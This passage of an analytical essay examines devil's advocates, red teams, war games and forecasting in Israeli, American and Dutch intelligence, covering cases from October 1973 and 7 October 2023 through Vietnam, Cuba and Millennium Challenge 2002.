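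Other people knew more about how Hamas might attack. Military Intelligence had obtained 2018 and 2022 versions of Hamas's plan for a large invasion, which it called "Jericho Wall". A warrant officer in Unit 8200, its eavesdropping service, warned that Hamas was preparing for such an attack. An officer in the Gaza Division also noticed that Hamas's training resembled the plan, but a superior dismissed the idea as not serious. The situation was a little like a hidden-profile task, because one person argued that Hamas wanted a fight soon while others knew what kind of fight it was practising. Someone who had taken both seriously would have had much more reason for alarm.

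Military Intelligence had a procedure for bringing such views together, but no one used it. Kuperwasser writes that nobody published a "different opinion" paper before the attack and that the warrant officer's warnings reached only a small group. To his knowledge, the directorate had stopped holding its daily warning discussion and using its list of warning signs long before. At least five bodies shared responsibility for warning about Gaza, but they used similar information and methods and made the same mistake.

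About two weeks before the attack, the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, asked Military Intelligence to check its assessment of Hamas again. The request was well suited to the review department, but according to Kuperwasser, the directorate gave it to the head of the research division's own Palestinian section, who saw no need to change the assessment.

Experts disagree about how much any reviewer could have achieved. Bar-Joseph considers 2023 mainly a failure to collect information, because no source reported Hamas's decision to attack. Kuperwasser thinks Israel had enough information and misread it, which is the kind of error a devil's advocate exists to catch. The army's inquiry, which it summarised for the press in February 2025, partly supports both views. It found large and long-standing gaps in what Military Intelligence knew about Hamas's strategy, and a lack of criticism,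 doubt and argument among its researchers.

A reviewer could argue for an alert without convincing anyone that an attack was likely. Kuperwasser gives an example of what analysts could have said on the night of 6 October. If there was a 30% chance that the signs pointed to a limited ground raid, and a 30% chance that any such raid was imminent, then the chance of an imminent raid was only 9%. Even so, alerting the border units would have been a small burden compared with the harm of being caught unprepared.

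Israel also overestimated its own capabilities. Kuperwasser notes that the intelligence services overrated their access to Hamas's secrets, and that they and the army's leaders expected the border barrier and the troops there to stop a large attack even without warning. Israel had made similar mistakes in 1973, when Zeira trusted his listening devices and ministers trusted the army. As far as reports of his letter show, the head of the review department challenged the assessment of Hamas but not the confidence in the barrier.

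### The reforms after October 2023

The army presented the last of its lessons from 7 October at a conference on 4 October 2026. According to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026), the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said the army must not tolerate "people-pleasing discourse, intellectual tyranny or the suppression of critical thinking". He gave a certificate to the warrant officer from Unit 8200 who had warned although no one had assigned her to object.

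The Israeli news outlet Arutz Sheva reported that same month that the army had re-established the review department in an expanded form to challenge the directorate's assessments systematically. Ynetnews adds that Military Intelligence now aims to question itself daily and gives more prominence to minority assessments. Both reports summarise the army's own statements, and neither gives the department's new size or explains how it will get commanders to listen. The reports are evidence that the army still believes in such a unit, as it did after 1973, but they are not yet evidence that it works better than before.

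A different reform may matter more. Military Intelligence now intends to focus on changes in an enemy's capabilities and readiness, and to give less weight to the enemy's intentions and to reassuring signs. This will make it harder for analysts to do what Zeira did and explain away an enemy's preparations. Analysts will also raise more false alarms, which are expensive because Israel relies on reservists with civilian jobs. If commanders tire of false alarms, the next real warning may get no more attention than those of September 2023 did.

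Arutz Sheva also reports that Central Command, which is responsible for the West Bank, uses red teams to challenge its own operational thinking. This is closer to an assessment of Israel's own side than anything the review department has established, though there are no results to judge it by.

### How good is the record?

The department's reputation rests on a handful of cases. The historians selected four from fifty years, and they credit the department with a correct warning in only two, Lebanon and the missile. The officers who describe these cases took part in them and say openly that their accounts are personal and one-sided. The Maarachot history draws on interviews with many former heads of the department, who are more likely to remember warnings that came true than warnings that did not.

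Nobody has published a count of the department's false warnings, so it is hard to say how seriously commanders should have taken the 2023 papers. As an invented example, suppose a major attack comes after 10 of every 1,000 months, and the department warns of 6 of those attacks. If it also warns in 50 of the other 990 months, the chance of an attack after a warning is about 11%. If it warns in 300 of them, the chance is only about 2%. The army could work out the real numbers from its files.

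The historians say the department shouldn't be judged by its accuracy. If it were more accurate than the research division, they argue, Military Intelligence should put it in charge of all research. That doesn't follow, because a small team could be right about most of the few assessments it chooses to challenge and still be unable to write the hundreds of others. The historians argue more convincingly that the department costs so little that it needs to be right only occasionally, provided that someone acts on its advice when it is.

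They would rather judge the department by whether it creates competition between interpretations, which pushes researchers to examine their assumptions. The department could have this benefit even if the files show no trace of it. The Leiden blog likewise concludes that Israeli analysts have to be ready to defend their work, and that the department has partly contained groupthink. INSS points to the department's survival for five decades as a sign that Israel needs it. But Military Intelligence kept the department even as, by Kuperwasser's account, people paid it less and less attention. Haliva supported the publication of the Maarachot history and honoured its authors with a prize for creative thinking. A year later, he was in charge when the department's warnings went unheeded.

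The department did badly in 2023 even by the historians' measure. Its head offered a rival interpretation of Hamas in writing and in person, which should have started the kind of competition the historians describe. But when a general asked for the official interpretation to be checked, the officer responsible for that interpretation checked it himself.

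## Challenge mechanisms in American and Dutch intelligence

The October 1973 war surprised American intelligence agencies as well as Israel's. The American agencies' leaders also considered creating a permanent devil's advocate, but dropped the idea after more than a year of discussion. The agencies later adopted milder ways of challenging their judgements, while the Netherlands set up an office more like the Israeli one. When researchers tested one of the American techniques on working analysts, it did not make them more accurate. The evidence is better for the simpler practice of writing forecasts down as probabilities and scoring them.

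### The American attempt of 1973 to 1975

Two days before the attack, a joint report by the American agencies called a major Arab-Israeli war "unlikely for the immediate future". William Colby, who had become director of central intelligence only a month earlier, ran the CIA and coordinated the other agencies. Later that October, he wrote to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that the agencies had failed to give a clear warning. The two men agreed that the problem was more how the agencies had interpreted the facts than a lack of facts. Colby wanted the agencies' work to include "an automatic challenge" to the consensus.

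Kissinger seemed a promising reader for such a challenge because, unlike the leaders Betts complained about, he was at least asking for more than one view. In June he had asked Colby for alternative interpretations and said he did not want consensus language.

Colby's staff noted that everyone wanted a challenge mechanism and predicted a quarrel over the details. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for the wider intelligence community, had one of his officers play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts from several agencies. Graham told Colby that the idea deserved more trials and asked how to make the role permanent. By November, officials had tried a devil's advocate three times, including on a paper about Soviet policy towards the West. These trials could show whether the role was workable, but not whether it improved the agencies' judgements.

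That month, the Product Review Division of Colby's staff finished a proposal based mainly on interviews with current and former managers. The division chose them because the scheme needed their support to succeed. A devil's advocate would also criticise their papers, and most of them opposed a permanent mechanism.

Many managers wanted analysts and their supervisors to argue about a judgement while drafting it. That would catch mistakes early, but it relied on the same offices that had agreed on the wrong answer in October 1973. One senior officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a rival conclusion that the agencies had no reason to believe. This is a good objection to a paper that only states the opposite view, but it is weaker if the agencies also print their reply, because policymakers can then judge how well the analysts answered the criticism.

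Some of the sceptics made an exception for judgements that would do serious harm if wrong. This is sensible, because a leader should accept more false alarms when a missed error would do more damage.

The options ranged from an occasional challenger to a new office as large as the whole staff of national intelligence officers, who oversaw the agencies' joint assessments. The most useful result of the episode is the division's finding that managers preferred the options least likely to have a real impact. A leader who consults the people to be challenged and picks the option they like best will probably get a weak one, although their dislike of a stronger option doesn't show that it would work.

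George Carver, who supervised the national intelligence officers, sent a reply titled "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it would be rash to assume they always are. However, the case for a devil's advocate requires only that majorities be wrong often enough, and with bad enough results, to justify the effort of checking.

In February 1975, Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or dangerous if wrong. He would follow the paper from start to finish and collect other people's dissents. But Carver would decide when to appoint the advocate, and he had just told Wilson that an elaborate mechanism was not the best solution.

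No record has been found of Colby acting on the proposal, and no unit or directive followed. The main reason was probably resistance from the managers, who would have had to run the system. By then the surprise attack was also 16 months in the past, and Congress had begun to investigate the CIA for spying on Americans. Israel had stronger reasons to act because it had lost more than 2,500 soldiers, whereas the Americans had misjudged a war between other countries.

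In 1977 the CIA set up a panel of three senior outsiders whose duties were supposed to include acting as devil's advocate on important papers. Five years later, the panel reported that devil's advocacy had a mixed record but might be valuable, and recommended trying it on one or two subjects, which was as far as Graham had got in 1974.

### Team B

The best-known American challenge began in August 1975, when the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of private citizens, asked for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. Critics of détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union, thought the official estimates were too reassuring. Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

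Three teams of outsiders, the B teams, each competed with the government analysts who were updating the official estimate. The teams on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively and without publicity. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with the much broader question of Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

Bush and a committee of the advisory board selected Team B's members. According to the team's own report, they deliberately chose experts known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. General Graham, who had wanted a devil's advocate two years earlier, was one of them.

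Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the agencies' analysts of mirror imaging, or assuming that foreign leaders think like their own. That assumption was reasonable to question, but the team made some alarming estimates of its own. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. According to Anne Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise, the actual number was 235.

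Some of the team's reasoning would have led to alarm whatever the evidence. The team found no sign that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without listening for them, yet suggested that the navy might already have secretly deployed a system that could. Finding evidence of such a system would also have been a reason to worry, because it would have made the system's existence more likely. The failure to find any should therefore have made the team think it less likely, even if only slightly.

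Somebody soon leaked the report, and opponents of détente used it in their campaign. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who developed many of the agency's later techniques, remembered the exercise as "entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries".

Team B shows that a challenge can encourage escalation instead of restraining it. Challengers argue against the official view, so if that view is reassuring, they will argue that the threat is greater. When a government is considering an arms build-up, an exaggerated account of the enemy's strength can make it more likely to escalate. Whoever picks the challengers can also decide the result in advance. Team B's members were known pessimists, so Bush should have learned little from their pessimistic conclusions alone, though he could still examine their arguments.

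A challenge can also support a calmer assessment. In 1986 an official sent the director of central intelligence a paper disputing the common view that an Iranian victory over Iraq would threaten American interests. It made a case that victory would reduce the risk of further Iranian attacks and encourage moderation in Tehran. In 2005, the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction recommended more groups to argue against the prevailing view. It added that these groups must not always take a harder line, which it considered a flaw of Team B.

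### The Red Cell and the 2004 law

The CIA got a permanent challenge unit only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days after the attacks, the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, ordered the agency to create a "red cell" to think unconventionally about intelligence problems. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency also created a post for a devil's advocate.

The Red Cell writes short papers meant to provoke thought rather than give an authoritative judgement. By March 2003, it was on its 107th report. Two papers from the week before the invasion of Iraq were about what might happen if Saddam Hussein went into exile. This was a useful question because exile might have made the war unnecessary.

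The Red Cell is small, separate from the main analytic offices and limited to selected subjects. Managers in 1974 would have found most of this acceptable. Its analysts don't claim that their papers are right, so the papers can't embarrass the analysts responsible for the official view, but policymakers can also easily ignore them. A small unit also can't check everything. The Red Cell was about a year old when the agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had active weapons of mass destruction programmes.

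In 2004 Congress passed an intelligence reform law that created a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies. The law required the director to conduct alternative analysis, which it also called "red team analysis", of the agencies' conclusions. A 2007 directive told analysts to include alternatives "where appropriate" and to use structured techniques "to the extent possible". Both phrases give managers a lot of discretion, and in 1974 managers had preferred the mildest options.

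These methods still have official standing. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) treats red-team analysis as one of the agencies' established tools. But a legal duty to produce alternatives guarantees only the first of the five steps from objection to outcome. It doesn't show how often an alternative has led a president or a general to change course.

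### The Dutch devil's advocate

The Dutch military intelligence service has had a devil's advocate since 2008. Alexander Claver, who holds the post, wrote the main public account of it in an article published by Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank. He also co-wrote a 2021 study of the office's first twelve years.

Claver's small team reports directly to the head of the service and has access to all its information. In its early years, it reviewed dozens of papers a year. It aims to test whether an assessment is logical and consistent rather than to prove it wrong, and it discusses its findings with the analysts. This is closer to peer review than to the Israeli practice of *ipcha mistabra*. It should also reduce the problem of reviewers having to argue views they don't hold, because they can report faults they believe they have found.

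The Dutch office has gone further than Israel's review department in examining its own service. It assessed how much the service depended on information from foreign allies and whether its analytic methods worked. From 2012, when budgets were tight, it designed a system for matching the service's resources to the intelligence its customers needed. It has recently begun to check the data and algorithms that analysts rely on.

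Some departments resented this and came to see the devil's advocate as a management inspector rather than a colleague. Claver credits steady support from senior leaders with protecting the office. His account suggests that a challenger can examine his own organisation for years if its leaders back him, but that people may become more defensive when the findings could affect how their department is run.

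Claver believes the office has made the service's work more credible and resilient, but he gives no example of an important judgement it changed. His account, like the Israeli ones, comes from someone with a stake in the institution. It is better evidence of how to keep such an office going than of whether the office makes intelligence more accurate.

### Tests of structured analytic techniques

American agencies have put much of their effort into structured analytic techniques, the written procedures that include devil's advocacy. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) reviewed 63 finished intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014 and found signs of a technique in only 18. Ten of these used alternative scenarios, one set a Team A against a Team B, and none reported using a devil's advocate. Analysts may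 have used techniques without mentioning them, but the pattern resembles the preferences of 1974, since scenarios rarely require anyone to tell a colleague he is wrong.

The papers that used the techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, whereas the others mostly assumed that current trends would continue. But Artner and colleagues did not check which papers turned out to be right. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for subjects where the future was especially uncertain, which might explain the difference. The researchers presented the review as a pilot for a larger study.

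*Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence*, a critique by Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018), gives two reasons why the techniques might not improve accuracy. Most of them push analysts in one direction, for example away from overconfidence, and so could make a cautious analyst too cautious. They also neglect noise, the random variation between analysts or between one analyst's judgements on different days. A procedure with many vague steps could add noise, because two analysts may carry out each step differently.

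Researchers have tested one technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), more thoroughly than most. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She rates how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). She then adds up only the negative ratings and favours the explanation with the fewest points against it. ACH is meant to stop people from collecting evidence for an answer they already like.

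Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, use a small example to show what can go wrong. Their numbers could easily describe a problem like that of October 1973:

| Explanation | Ratings of five reports | ACH score |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy is preparing to attack | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | −2 |
| The enemy is holding an exercise | 0, 0, 1, 0, −1 | −1 |

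Four of the five reports strongly fit an attack, but ACH favours the exercise because it ignores everything in an explanation's favour.

Mandel and his colleagues tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, first had half a day of training in ACH and were told to use it. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe was the Conda, with a probability of 46%. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the same analysts reached their answers.

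| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Considered how informative each clue was | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Checked how far the answer depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 (60%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 (64%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |

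The training changed how analysts worked but made almost no difference to how often they were right. Both groups did only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The trained analysts paid more attention to which clues were informative, but most neglected the population shares, which are not part of ACH. This omission was serious because the clues alone fit the rarest tribe at least as well as they fit Conda.

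Only five of the 25 analysts followed ACH's rule to count just the evidence against each explanation, so a supporter of ACH could object that most did not use it properly. But analysts in a busy office will probably not follow the rule more closely, since these analysts had been trained that same day and had the steps in front of them. The rule itself also seems to be part of the problem.

With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also used a single puzzle with exact probabilities, whereas real intelligence is incomplete and sometimes deliberately false. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why ACH would help more with harder problems if it doesn't help with an easy one. That is plausible, but a checklist might be more useful when analysts have more to remember.

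In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tried a more realistic task, with evidence from sources of varying reliability. Again, those of their 227 participants who used ACH did no better than those who didn't. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) point out another weakness. Analysts rate the evidence one item at a time, so they may not notice when items are connected. For example, two reports of an exercise might come from the same misinformed officer.

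None of these experiments tested a devil's advocate or a Team B, so they don't show that those devices fail. The laboratory research on devil's advocates left open whether the benefit comes from dissent or from the structure that a procedure gives to a discussion. ACH provides plenty of structure but doesn't require anyone to disagree, so its poor results are a reason to doubt that structure alone is enough.

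### Scored forecasts

Intelligence agencies could also improve the accuracy of their forecasts by measuring it. A forecaster states the probability that an event will happen by a given date, and someone later records whether it did. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

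If an officer gives ten operations a 90% chance of success and seven succeed, her average score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time. If she had said 70%, she would have scored a better 0.21. Both too much and too little confidence worsen the score, so it avoids the one-sidedness that Chang, Berdini and colleagues criticised.

Training seems to improve this kind of forecasting. American intelligence funded a four-year series of tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by 6 to 11% compared with no training. The gain is modest, but it is in accuracy about real events rather than in the number of objections or the range of scenarios. Friedman's two-minute reading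 on overconfidence also made officials more accurate, though only on survey questions.

An agency can also correct forecasts after its analysts have made them. If its records show that events rated 70% likely happen 85% of the time, it can raise 70% forecasts to 85%. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that such corrections removed much of the underconfidence in Canadian intelligence forecasts. In the tribe experiment, Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts. This reduced the average error by 61%, a far larger improvement than ACH training produced.

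Averaging forecasts cancels out mistakes that point in different directions, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If every analyst in October 1973 had assumed that Egypt would not fight without new aircraft, their average would have been wrong too. A good objector could have questioned that assumption, so forecasting is not a full substitute for a challenge. Stebbins and colleagues recommend combining forecasting with red teams and scenarios.

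Scores would also help a leader decide how much to trust an objector. A devil's advocate who had to give a probability with every warning would soon have a record of hits and false alarms. The leader could use that record to estimate the likelihood ratio of the advocate's next warning, instead of relying on the advocate's reputation or a few famous cases.

Scoring is harder to apply to the decision to start a war, because a government makes very few such decisions. But the decision usually depends on smaller claims about the government's own side that can be scored beforehand. A general staff could forecast how many of its vehicles will be fit to move by 1 March, or whether a fuel depot will open on time. If only half of the events it calls 90% likely happen, the leader has good reason to doubt its 90% forecast for the invasion. Someone outside the chain of command should count the results,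 since a commander who has promised 200 working vehicles can reach that number by loosening the definition of "working".

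## Dissenters, war games and red teams before decisions to use force

Leaders deciding whether to use force have often heard a sound objection and gone ahead anyway. In 1964 a senior American official predicted that bombing North Vietnam would not make it give up, and two Pentagon war games pointed to the same result. President Johnson read the official's arguments closely and found them troubling, but he thought withdrawing would be worse than fighting a war he might lose. Cases like this may make objections look more futile than they are, because historians write about the wars that happened and seldom notice the ones that objections prevented.

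### George Ball's memoranda on Vietnam

George Ball, the in-house devil's advocate whom Thomson described, was the second most senior official in the State Department. He had doubts about Vietnam before he became the devil's advocate. In November 1961 he warned President Kennedy that sending combat troops could put 300,000 Americans in the jungle within five years, and Kennedy told him he was "crazier than hell".

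In the autumn of 1964 Ball spent about two weeks dictating a memorandum of some 70 pages, at home in the early hours because he could not use his staff. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, it set out four options: carry on as before, take over the war, bomb the North or work for a political settlement. Ball favoured a settlement. On 5 October he sent copies to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. Ball recalled in *Interview I* (1971) that McNamara treated it "like a poisonous snake".

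Ball did not send the memorandum to Johnson, who was busy with an election. Ball later remembered the president receiving it in January 1965, but White (2007), in *George Ball's Dissent in the 1960s*, uses the transcript of a telephone call to date the handover to 24 February. If White is right, Johnson had already approved a sustained bombing campaign when he received the fullest case against bombing. Ball had also kept quiet at two meetings earlier in February where he could have objected in person.

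Johnson liked to tell Ball, "You're my devil's advocate". Ball (1981) called this a "protective device", because if news of his dissent leaked, the White House could say he was only playing a part. He insisted that he had meant what he said, and his warning to Kennedy supports this claim. But Johnson had also assigned him the role. On 19 September 1964, after Ball argued against sending a naval patrol back into the Gulf of Tonkin, Johnson asked him to critique the case for it. Ball started his memorandum soon afterwards.

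So Ball was both an authentic dissenter and a licensed one, and the licence seems to have helped him speak. White points out that Ball attended 25 meetings on Vietnam with Kennedy and never repeated his warning. When Johnson vowed not to lose in Vietnam, two days after Kennedy's assassination, Ball said nothing. In August 1964 he helped draft the resolution that allowed the president to use force there as he saw fit, which Congress passed. White thinks Ball was afraid of becoming isolated.

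This complicates the lesson of Nemeth's experiments, in which sincere critics had less influence when they were assigned the role of devil's advocate. Those critics followed a script and always spoke, but a real official may hold an objection for years and not voice it until someone asks.

From February to July 1965 Ball sent the president a series of memoranda. Johnson evidently read them, because he would challenge Ball on particular pages without looking at the text. Two or three times he ended a meeting by siding with Ball against McNamara and Bundy. According to Ball, the administration went ahead anyway a couple of weeks later, as events moved on and pressure grew. His objections therefore reached the fourth of the five steps from objection to outcome, a changed decision, but the change did not last. Ball believed he had slowed the escalation. He may have, but Johnson was reluctant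 to escalate anyway, and Ball is the main source on his own influence.

Johnson wanted only one devil's advocate. When Ball wrote in February 1965 that Llewellyn Thompson, a colleague at the State Department, shared his doubts about bombing, the president showed little interest. Several advisers who had changed their minds would have been harder to discount than one who always objected, and White thinks Johnson disliked the idea of Ball winning converts.

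The final argument came on 21 July 1965, over McNamara's proposal to send 175,000 troops. Ball predicted a long war in which American troops would struggle in the jungle, public support would fall as casualties rose, and the United States would finally be defeated. Johnson called a second meeting that afternoon so that Ball could offer an alternative. Ball suggested making demands so unacceptable to South Vietnam's government that it would ask the Americans to leave. Johnson worried about breaking the word of three presidents. Ball replied that it would look worse if the mightiest power in the world could not beat guerrillas. A week later Johnson announced that he was sending the troops.

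The two men disagreed most about how much harm withdrawal would do. According to the Defense Department's secret history of the war, reproduced in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*, Ball alone accepted a certain but limited humiliation to avoid a possible military defeat later. Suppose that losing a war would do 100 units of harm and withdrawing now would do 40. Ignoring the casualties of a war that is won, fighting makes sense only if the chance of losing is below 40%. If withdrawing would do 90 units of harm, fighting makes sense even with an 85% chance of losing. A president who believes withdrawal is that harmful can accept nearly everything Ball said about jungles and casualties and still send the troops.

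Much of the supposed harm of losing South Vietnam came from the domino theory, which held that if the country fell to communism, most of South-East Asia would follow. According to Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, when Johnson asked intelligence analysts for their view in June 1964, they replied that no other country, with the possible exception of Cambodia, was likely to fall quickly. This was a good challenge to the most important assumption, but it came too late and from people who were not in the room. The National Security Council had made the theory part of official policy more than two months earlier.

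Ball also questioned whether his own government could control itself. He warned that the pressure for a larger war would become irresistible, and that a country "on the tiger's back" could not be sure of choosing when to get off. His assessment was accurate. His rank allowed him to make it in front of the president, which no colonel in a review department could have done. Even so, he felt at a disadvantage because he was Rusk's deputy and Rusk disagreed with him.

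### The SIGMA war games

While Ball was forming his case, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, tested the idea of bombing in a war game. The game, SIGMA I-64, ran from 6 to 9 April 1964, with three teams of about 15 people each, according to the Hoover Institution's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*. A Blue team played the United States, a Red team played its opponents, and a control team judged the results of their moves.

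Blue, which included firm believers in air power, bombed the North. Red absorbed heavy damage and increased military pressure on the South. By the end, Blue could either expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose prestige. Ford, who took part as a CIA officer, recalls that General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, angrily said the game was rigged.

More senior officials played a second game in September, and it ended much as the first had. The Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) reports that General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam, which responded to simulated bombing by sending more troops south. North Vietnam did the same after the real bombing began in 1965 and won the war ten years later.

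The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting when the bombing campaign started and when American marines landed at Da Nang. Since a scenario has to date each move, the match may have been luck. The prediction that North Vietnam would escalate in response was more useful, because a planner could have acted on it.

The players drew different conclusions from the games. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that both Ball and John McCone, the director of the CIA, lost confidence in bombing. Ball asked Rusk in a letter why they were considering air attacks when a game had just shown them to be ineffective. LeMay, Bundy and McNamara criticised the games. One complaint was that the games gave too little weight to air power.

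The complaint was reasonable in principle, because the control team decides how much damage the bombs do, and its scepticism can affect the result. But the second game had different players and reached the same conclusion, which made it harder to blame the people running the first. The critics could also have asked for another game with more destructive bombing, which might have been informative because McCone held that any US bombing of the North should be sudden and large-scale. Evidence that gradual bombing would fail could therefore support a bigger attack as well as restraint, much as Team B's challenge supported a larger arms build-up.

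It is unclear whether the results reached the president. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that they got past McNamara, but Robert Johnson, a State Department official who ran a related study, thought the president had probably read them. The games did reach senior officials, some of whom had played in them. They changed Ball's and McCone's minds, but there is little sign that the games affected the decision.

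Robert Johnson's study had reached a similar conclusion before the first game. In early 1964 Walt Rostow, the State Department's chief policy planner, proposed threatening to bomb North Vietnam's factories, on the theory that its leaders would call off the war to protect them. Johnson's group examined the idea for about two weeks and concluded that the leaders cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about their industry. It also advised the government to decide beforehand how far it was prepared to go, because bombing would make it harder to back down. Officials restricted the report so tightly that Ball got a copy only unofficially.

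Robert Johnson later admitted that the study had one weakness, which was that his group could not suggest any other strategy that would have prevented a communist victory. McNamara made the same point whenever Ball objected, by asking what Ball proposed to do instead. An objector who has no better plan can still be right that the current one will fail, but leaders who feel they must do something are likely to keep it.

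Officials also softened bad news as they passed it up. Ford describes a gloomy first draft of an intelligence estimate on South Vietnam. The director of the CIA sent it back and told its writers to consult the experts on Vietnam, who were the officials running the policy. As in Israel sixty years later, these officials were checking their own judgement. In the final version, of April 1963, the writers said that communist progress "has been blunted". Less than four weeks later, riots began a crisis that ended with the overthrow and murder of South Vietnam's president.

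### Kennedy's two decisions on Cuba

People who believe that better procedures lead to better decisions often compare two of Kennedy's decisions on Cuba. In April 1961 he approved a CIA plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, where Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. In October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles on the island, he chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

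Kennedy heard objections to the Bay of Pigs landing before it took place in 1961. Senator William Fulbright spoke against it at a meeting with him. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, opposed it in memoranda but said little in meetings, which he later regretted. The Joint Chiefs gave the plan a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible for that phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against, which Kennedy could hardly have taken as encouragement if the officer had written them down.

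Kennedy wanted to hide America's part in the plan, so the CIA moved the landing to a quieter place, far from the mountains where the exiles might have taken refuge. This change, made out of concern about the plan, probably made the outcome worse.

In 1962 Kennedy gathered a group of advisers known as ExComm, whose deliberations Irving Janis treated as a model of how to avoid groupthink. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely. His brother Robert and his aide Theodore Sorensen questioned everyone's arguments. Separate groups wrote out the cases for a blockade and an air strike and then criticised each other's papers, which is close to dialectical inquiry and to what George later called multiple advocacy.

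Historians have good reasons to doubt that this procedure explains the difference. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy presidential library, concluded from the recordings that the president resisted military action most, often against the majority of his advisers. Stern also found Robert Kennedy more hawkish than his memoir suggests. The settlement also included a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, which Kennedy discussed with a few advisers and kept from the rest of ExComm.

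In a 1998 reassessment of groupthink, the psychologist Roderick Kramer argued that political calculation explains the Bay of Pigs better than a wish for harmony. Kennedy had inherited the plan from President Eisenhower and would have looked weak if he had cancelled it. By the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, he had learned to distrust assurances from the CIA and the generals, and a mistake could have led to nuclear war. The two decisions differ in so many ways that we can't tell from them how much the procedure contributed.

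Vietnam is another reason for doubt. Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and Ball had all sat on ExComm. Lyndon Johnson attended as vice president, and Ball remembered him as saying little and leaning towards a hard line. Three years after going through the process that Janis admired, these men still chose a war that only one of them strongly opposed.

### Iraq

In the summer of 2002, while the US government was considering invading Iraq, the military ran a $250 million exercise called Millennium Challenge. It combined live forces with computer simulation to test new ways of fighting, not the invasion plan itself. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red forces.

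According to OODA Loop, Van Riper expected Blue to attack, so he struck first, using missiles and small boats to sink a fleet of 16 American ships in the simulation. The command running the exercise refloated the ships and carried on. Van Riper called the exercise "rigged" and says the command then forbade him to shoot down approaching aircraft, ruled out some of his weapons and ordered him to reveal where some of his units were.

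The command had a fair reason for the restart, because it had gathered thousands of people for a three-week exercise and most of them still needed training. But a spokesman also claimed that the exercise had validated all the major concepts Blue was testing, while the command admitted in its own report that Red's freedom had been "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". If Blue was going to win whether its concepts were good or bad, its victory was no evidence for them, and the useful result was the loss of the fleet before the restart.

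In August 2002, the senior mentor to the Red forces wrote a report on how the limits on Red could affect the evaluation, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (National Security Archive, 2002). The Pentagon released part of it only in 2024, eleven years after a request, according to the National Security Archive (2024). In the meantime, the exercise became a standard example in teaching about war games. Anderson and Dilegge, one of whom served on the Red team, use it in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) to show how not to run a war game.

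The journalist who requested the report says its findings foreshadowed the challenges of the 2003 invasion. The connection is loose, because American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks and faced nothing like Van Riper's attack on the fleet. The disaster came during the occupation, which a game about attacking ships could not have tested.

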